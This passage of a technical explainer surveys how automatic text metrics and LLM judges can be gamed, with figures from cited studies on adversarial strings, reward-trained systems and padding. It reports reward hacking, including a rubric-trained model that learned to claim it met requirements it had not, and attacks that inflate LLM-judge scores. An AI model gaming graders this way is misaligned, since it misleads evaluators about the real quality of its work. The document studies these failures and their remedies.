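ROUGE remains common despite these problems. *References Matter* found it in 79% of summarisation papers from recent conferences, compared with 44% for BERTScore. According to the paper, such metrics are popular because they are simple and reproducible, need little computing power, and are easy to adapt to other languages. An LLM judge can be expensive on a large test set, so Adlakha and colleagues used recall for their full evaluation even though GPT-4's judgements matched people's more closely.

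These advantages matter most during development. A team can score every new version of a summariser on the same articles, with the same references, settings and length limit, and get the result in minutes. If the ROUGE score suddenly falls, something in the output has changed, and the team should read a sample to find out what. They should also read a sample when the score rises, especially if they have been choosing versions by their ROUGE scores.

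## Do metrics that compare meaning resist gaming?

Newer metrics use language models to compare meaning, so unlike overlap metrics, they can accept a correct answer that shares no words with the reference. But their scores can also depend on features of the text unrelated to whether it is correct.

These metrics differ in what they compare the candidate with. BERTScore and BLEURT use a reference, as ROUGE does. QAGS, SummaC and AlignScore check whether the source document supports the summary. Claim-counting metrics check for support in Wikipedia or search results, and LLM judges can make any of these comparisons.

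### Comparing words as vectors

BERTScore uses a language model to turn every token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context. It measures the similarity of two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. It then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text:

precision = average, over the candidate's tokens, of the highest similarity to any reference token

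recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest similarity to any candidate token

F1 combines the two as before.

Mu and Lim found that a single full stop, submitted as the summary of every article, averaged about 0.892 on BERTScore. The best real summariser in their comparison, SimCLS, scored 0.889, and the weakest scored 0.864.

A candidate that is only a full stop probably has a precision close to 1, because nearly every reference contains a full stop that matches it almost perfectly. Recall compares every word of the reference with that same full stop, and it must be high too. Even if precision were exactly 1, an F1 of 0.892 would require a recall of 0.892 ÷ (2 − 0.892), or about 0.8. The average word in a reference must therefore have a similarity of at least 0.8 to a full stop. When unrelated tokens are this similar, the differences between good and bad summaries have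 to fit into a narrow range near the top of the scale. The BERTScore software has an option that spreads the scores out, but it applies the same linear formula to all of them, so the full stop would keep its lead.

Mu and Lim used a genetic algorithm to make the string of symbols that they put in front of their sentence fragments. The algorithm starts with random strings, keeps those with the highest BERTScore, and recombines and alters them. Although they fitted the string to only a handful of reference summaries, it scored well against almost any other. They made it long enough to fill the 512 tokens that the language model can process, so the fragments did not affect the score.

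When Mu and Lim averaged each system's ranks on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, this combined text came second, behind SimCLS and ahead of BART. Reporting several metrics therefore protects only weakly against gaming, because an attacker can combine tricks that each target a different metric.

### Metrics trained to score translations

Unlike BERTScore, BLEURT uses a language model trained on human ratings of translations to predict a rating from the candidate and the reference. COMET and UniTE work similarly but can also use the sentence being translated. BARTScore instead uses a language model to measure how probable one text is given the other.

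Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, looked for weaknesses in these metrics by training translation systems to score well on them. They first trained each system on reference translations. Then the system proposed 12 translations of each sentence, and further training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a metric measures quality well, training on it should also raise scores on other metrics, or at least not make them collapse. The table shows how some of the scores changed for English-to-German translation. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

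| Metric used for training | Change in that metric | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +13% |
| UniTE (reference only) | +19% | −32% | −12% | +3% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, the system trained on BLEURT produced one of two nearly identical German passages praising a hotel's location and staff, regardless of the input. One of these passages scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." A German-to-English system trained on BARTScore often just repeated the name of a holiday island.

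Yan and colleagues trace the hotel passage to the German–English training data, which contains many similar hotel reviews and so makes such sentences easy for the translation system to produce. They suggest that BLEURT does not penalise these sentences because its training data also came from translation collections. BARTScore's weakness is that it tends to give higher scores to text that is easy to generate, because it relies on a language model's probabilities.

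The damage varied with the language. Training on BLEURT worked reasonably well for translation into English, while training on BARTScore lowered the other metrics in every translation direction tested. Training on COMET or UniTE lowered BLEU scores, but this is harder to interpret because a good translation that words things differently from the reference also scores lower on BLEU.

BERTScore did well in this test, even though it scores a lone full stop higher than any real summary. It probably did well because training can only reward text that the system produces, and a working translation system doesn't produce a lone full stop.

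To remedy this, Yan and colleagues bring back information about individual words, either by continuing to train on the reference translations or by combining metrics. They report that this made the metrics more robust and improved the translations. The approach closely resembles the mixed training that kept Paulus and colleagues' summaries readable.

### Checking a summary against its source

A reference-based metric can reject a true statement because the reference leaves it out. Metrics of factual consistency avoid this by checking the summary against the document it summarises. QAGS, a question-based metric from 2020, does so in three steps:

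1. A language model writes questions that the summary answers.
2. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
3. The metric compares each pair of answers.

If the summary has the wrong date, the two answers about the date should differ. But QAGS compares the answers by word-level F1, so it also counts two short answers as a mismatch when they express the same meaning in different words.

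Other metrics test for entailment, or whether one text follows from another. SummaC splits the source and the summary into sentences, estimates how strongly each source sentence implies each summary sentence, and combines the results. AlignScore uses a model trained on a wider range of tasks. UniEval frames the check as a yes-or-no question for a language model, and MiniCheck uses a model trained on artificial examples.

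Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether text without any facts could raise these scores. For each metric, they took the highest-scoring fifth of summaries and found word pairs that were unusually common there, including "the document". They then wrote an unfinished phrase about the document and a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. They tested these texts both as replacements for the summary and as additions to it.

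On its own, this empty text scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding it to the summaries raised their scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting their factual errors did. The clear exception was ChatGPT-DA, in which GPT-4o-mini rates the summary's consistency with the source. It gave the altered summaries lower scores, and some of the explanations the researchers requested identified the added text as misleading.

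The table shows individual examples, which Ramprasad and Wallace chose because they were striking. The last column is the plain average of the first two scores.

| Metric | Summary alone | Empty text alone | Both together | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

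For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score equals the average of the scores each part gets separately. The doubtful claim is still there, but it now accounts for only half of the score. Scores from SummaC and AlignScore rose further, so averaging doesn't explain all of their increase.

Replacing the text of 115 summaries with a fixed phrase raised the scores three to eight times as much as upgrading from small models such as Llama-7B to large ones such as GPT-4.

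Only some kinds of empty text raise scores, however. A general remark about complex topics lowered the score on every metric. A disclaimer that the summary reflects one possible interpretation raised scores on UniEval and MiniCheck. Replacing the entire summary with this disclaimer even raised the score on ChatGPT-DA.

Scores from QuestEval, a question-based metric like QAGS, hardly changed in response to the empty text. But they also hardly changed when people corrected the errors in a summary, so their stability is no evidence that QuestEval measures accuracy.

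Copying text from the source also raises scores on these metrics. When Ramprasad and Wallace added an irrelevant sentence from the source to an inaccurate summary without fixing the error, its score rose on most of the metrics, often by as much as it would have if they had corrected it.

Ramprasad and Wallace also trained a small classifier to predict human judgments from surface features, including the summary's ROUGE-2 overlap with the source. All the metrics did worse on summaries the classifier got wrong. This suggests the metrics rely partly on the same surface features, though those summaries may also have subtler errors or doubtful human labels.

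### Counting supported claims

Claim-counting metrics give partial credit to a long answer that is right in some places and wrong in others. FActScore, a widely used one, has a language model break the answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information. It checks each statement against Wikipedia and reports the share it finds support for. SAFE checks statements against search results instead. VeriScore, which Chang and colleagues used to check their BLEU-trained model, is another claim-counting metric.

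The basic score is a precision, so padding can raise it. Suppose s of an answer's t claims have support, and someone adds a claims, of which g have support. The score rises if

(s + g) ÷ (t + a) > s ÷ t, which simplifies to g/a > s/t

Adding claims that are more reliable than the existing ones therefore raises the score. The answer "The novel was published in 1831" makes one false claim and scores 0. If the answer also states that the novel is a book, that it has an author and that people have read it, three of its four claims are supported and it scores 0.75, even though the date is still wrong.

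In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on biographies. They trained two language models, Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a weaker 2019 model with far less factual knowledge, to write either trivial statements about a person or the same easy facts over and over. The table shows the percentage of supported claims before and after the researchers applied a filter called Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
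|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

Without the filter, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher on FActScore than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition was harder for GPT-2, probably because a model needs at least one true fact about a person before repetition helps.

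Core removes claims that follow from one another, so a paraphrase earns no extra credit. It weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only obvious facts, such as that the subject is a person. It then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight.

The filter can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, their scores fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, although those of trivial answers fell much further, from 83.6% to 4.2%. The filter relies on entailment models to recognise paraphrases and obvious claims. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in those models affect the result and that other attacks may still work.

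Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors in how the claims are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes the lives of two men called Dick Hanley, an American football figure and a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each statement as true of one man or the other, so the paragraph can score 100% even though the person it describes doesn't exist.

### Training on claims and checklists

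Developers also use claim counts as training rewards, which can raise the score without improving the answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) first rewarded a model only for the share of its claims that had support. Precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. With an added reward for relevance, precision still rose by 23.1 points and the win rate reached 54.4%. A version that gave much more weight to detail made 88% more claims than the original model, but its win rate was only 45.7%.

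A relevance term helps only if it has enough influence on the reward. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined three methods. One of them, FactGRPO, included a relevance term in its reward, but the term contributed so little that true, off-topic claims earned as much as relevant ones. Another method rewarded brevity, and the third had a factuality term that had no useful effect on free-form questions. The paper therefore reports VeriScore both with and without a relevance filter.

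Scoring answers against a checklist of required facts keeps trivial claims from raising the score. If the checklist requires 1813 as the year of publication, stating that the novel is a book gets no credit. But as with recall, an answer that lists 1813 among several years may still pass unless the scoring also penalises contradictions. Someone also has to write a checklist for every question.

The checklist also needs a grader, usually an LLM judge, and models can learn to raise their scores by making unsupported claims. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained a model on scores from such checklists, known as rubrics. As training went on, the model's answers increasingly stated that they met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt asked for. The judge could still give these answers high scores.

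The researchers searched for phrases of this kind and had a language model regrade the suspect answers, this time quoting supporting text for each content requirement it marked as met. They withdrew credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. Requiring a quotation makes an empty claim easier to catch, but their keyword search could miss the same claim in unfamiliar wording.

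### ROUGE against newer metrics on short answers

Metrics that compare meaning aren't necessarily more accurate, even when nobody is gaming the score. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues compared five metrics with their LLM judge's labels for Llama's and Mistral's answers to the three question sets. The table gives AUROCs, which here measure how well each metric ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

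| Metric | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.933 | 0.706 | 0.801 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.627 |

ROUGE did best in three of the four columns and came a close second to UniEval in the other. This is consistent with the paper's main finding that ROUGE labels answers badly, because those labels depend on a cut-off and AUROC doesn't. The long correct answer about *Pride and Prejudice* falls below the 0.3 cut-off, but ROUGE still ranks it above the same sentence with the wrong year, 1831, which scores 0. Much of ROUGE's trouble with short answers comes from applying one cut-off to answers of different lengths.

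The right and wrong answers to a factual question often differ by a single name or number. BERTScore gives partial credit for words with similar vectors, and words that appear in similar contexts, such as "1989" and "1991", tend to have similar vectors. It may therefore give a wrong year too much credit. SummaC was designed for summaries of documents, so scoring short answers is an unusual use of it.

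Janiak and colleagues conclude that the newer metrics share ROUGE's shortcomings. Their table suggests that BERTScore is worse than ROUGE, since it agrees less with the judge for both models and both prompts. This comparison depends on the judge's labels, which also contain errors.

### Do good results carry over to other data?

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* that results like UniEval's success with Llama often don't carry over to other settings. They compared several kinds of metric with human labels on answers and dialogue replies that were supposed to agree with a supplied text. Q² is a question-based metric, and Critic is an entailment model trained on dialogues. The version of BERTScore used here compares the reply with the supplied text rather than with a reference.

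| Data | UniEval | BERTScore | Q² | Critic | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Begin, TC | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Begin, WoW | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

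Critic and GPT-4 give yes-or-no verdicts, so their columns use a different measure of agreement from the other three. Comparisons within a column are therefore safer than comparisons between columns. Chance is about 0.5 on both measures, and UniEval averages no better than that. Critic does well on the three Begin sets, which consist of dialogues like those it was trained on, but falls to around chance on HaluEval. Only GPT-4 stays clearly above chance on every dataset.

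Some of the better figures are also misleading. At their best cut-offs, UniEval and BERTScore labelled every reply in the CMU and TC sets a hallucination. Their figures looked respectable because most of the replies were hallucinations, and a program could have got the same result without reading any of them.

The metrics also correlated weakly with one another, so a team could reach different conclusions about the same model depending on which metric it chose. Kulkarni and colleagues combined five of them, including GPT-4. The combination scored 0.96 on one dataset but 0.42 on another, and its average of 0.72 was no better than GPT-4's alone.

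### How reliable are LLM judges?

An LLM judge can use the question to interpret an answer, which the other metrics mostly can't. It can accept "elevation" for "relief" in the question about topographic maps and still reject "23 episodes" for "24 episodes".

Judges have generally agreed with people more than the alternatives have. In the human study in *The Illusion of Progress*, the judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.72, close to the 0.80 between annotators. But agreement depends on the task. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites a study of multilingual fact-checking in which judges had limited accuracy and often gave no verdict, especially on less familiar topics and in languages with little training data.

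A judge may also rely on facts from its training instead of the text it is given. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini on Wikipedia articles altered to contradict well-known facts. It was supposed to rate summaries only by their agreement with the article. It rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original articles and 3.1% with the altered ones, because it sometimes gave a higher rating to a summary that was true in the real world but contradicted the article. The rate is low, but the same error could matter when a reference contains information newer than the judge's training data.

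Judges also tend to favour longer answers, and headings, lists and a confident tone can make an answer look better than it is. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) tested a form of padding by adding reworded copies of list items to answers that contained lists. Two of the three judges tested usually preferred the padded version, while GPT-4 rarely did. Padding can therefore mislead judges as well as formulas that count words, although a stronger judge can resist it better.

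Deliberate manipulation also works on LLM judges. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* cites experiments in which "null models", which return the same text for every question, won a surprisingly high share of comparisons on some automatic rankings.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of research on such attacks, describes a test of 15 attack methods and 7 defences on judges built from 12 models. The judges were vulnerable across many kinds of task, and simple attacks often worked well. Rewording a judge's instructions changed its resistance by as much as 40 percentage points. A commercial judging service blocked the usual attacks, but combining methods raised the average scores it gave from about 1.5 to more than 6.

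These results don't contradict ChatGPT-DA's good performance against empty sentences. Ramprasad and Wallace chose text that exploited patterns in how specialised metrics score text, whereas attacks on judges target the judge itself. GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are also old models, so their error rates may not apply to current judges. But replacing the judge changes the metric, which means repeating any attack tests.

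### Making metrics harder to game

To counter padding, AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking of chatbots, uses a statistical model to estimate how often the judge would prefer each chatbot if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This length control removes much of the reward for writing more. It doesn't show whether a particular long answer deserved to win because it was more complete, and it doesn't correct for false content in a short answer.

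Challenge sets test a metric on cases that expose a particular weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace's experiments, a model for such sets, started with an inaccurate summary, a version in which a person had corrected the errors, and several rewordings that should preserve the meaning. A good metric should raise the score for the correction and leave it almost unchanged for the rewordings. UniEval and MiniCheck often lowered the score when a sentence expressed the same fact with a negation. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, so a few may have changed the facts by accident.

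A metric's developers could add other checks that need no human ratings. A full stop, a fixed sentence and an unrelated answer should all score badly, and a label that is the same for every answer should earn no credit. These checks would have caught several of the failures above.

Mu and Lim go further and argue for attacking metrics the way security researchers attack software. They treat scoring as a machine-learning task in its own right, to be tested for accuracy and robustness, rather than as a minor part of building a summariser. Their genetic search needed only BERTScore's output scores, not access to its internal calculations, so anyone who can run a metric can try such an attack. Each successful attack gives developers a specific flaw to fix, and here a check for long runs of symbols would be enough.

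Another way to find faults in a metric is to train a system on it, as Yan and colleagues did. Researchers don't have to guess where the weakness lies, and the test resembles what may happen once developers use the score as a reward. But it covers only the kinds of text that the system can learn to produce. Different methods exposed the problems with BERTScore's full stop and BLEURT's hotel reviews, so a metric that passes one of these tests may still fail the other.

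Testing whether metrics can be gamed will likely become slower and more expensive as the metrics improve, because people may have to read fluent answers written to game them and confirm that the content is false.
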